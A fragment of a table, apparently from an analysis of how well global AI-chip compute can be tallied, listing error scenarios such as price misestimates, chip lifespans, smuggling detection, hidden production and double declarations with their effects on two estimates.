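|---|---|---|
| Price: Nvidia's chips cost 9% less than assumed (invented error) | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Lifespan: chips last five years on average (Weibull, k = 2), but the total includes every chip ever sold | −0.7 | −0.1, but −54% for a buyer whose chips are all five years old |
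| Omitted makers: they supply 10% of world capacity, all of it to unlisted owners | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Detection rate: 10% of smuggled capacity becomes known, not 25% | 0 | 0 for the remainder, +0.9 for a bound based on smuggling cases |
| Hidden production: an unknown maker used all the stockpiled foreign memory not assigned to Huawei | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| False scrapping: an owner hid 0.5 million (invented) and the estimator removed them from the total | +0.5 | +0.5 |
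| Double declaration: a host and an owner both declared the same 0.3 million (invented) | 0 | +0.3 |
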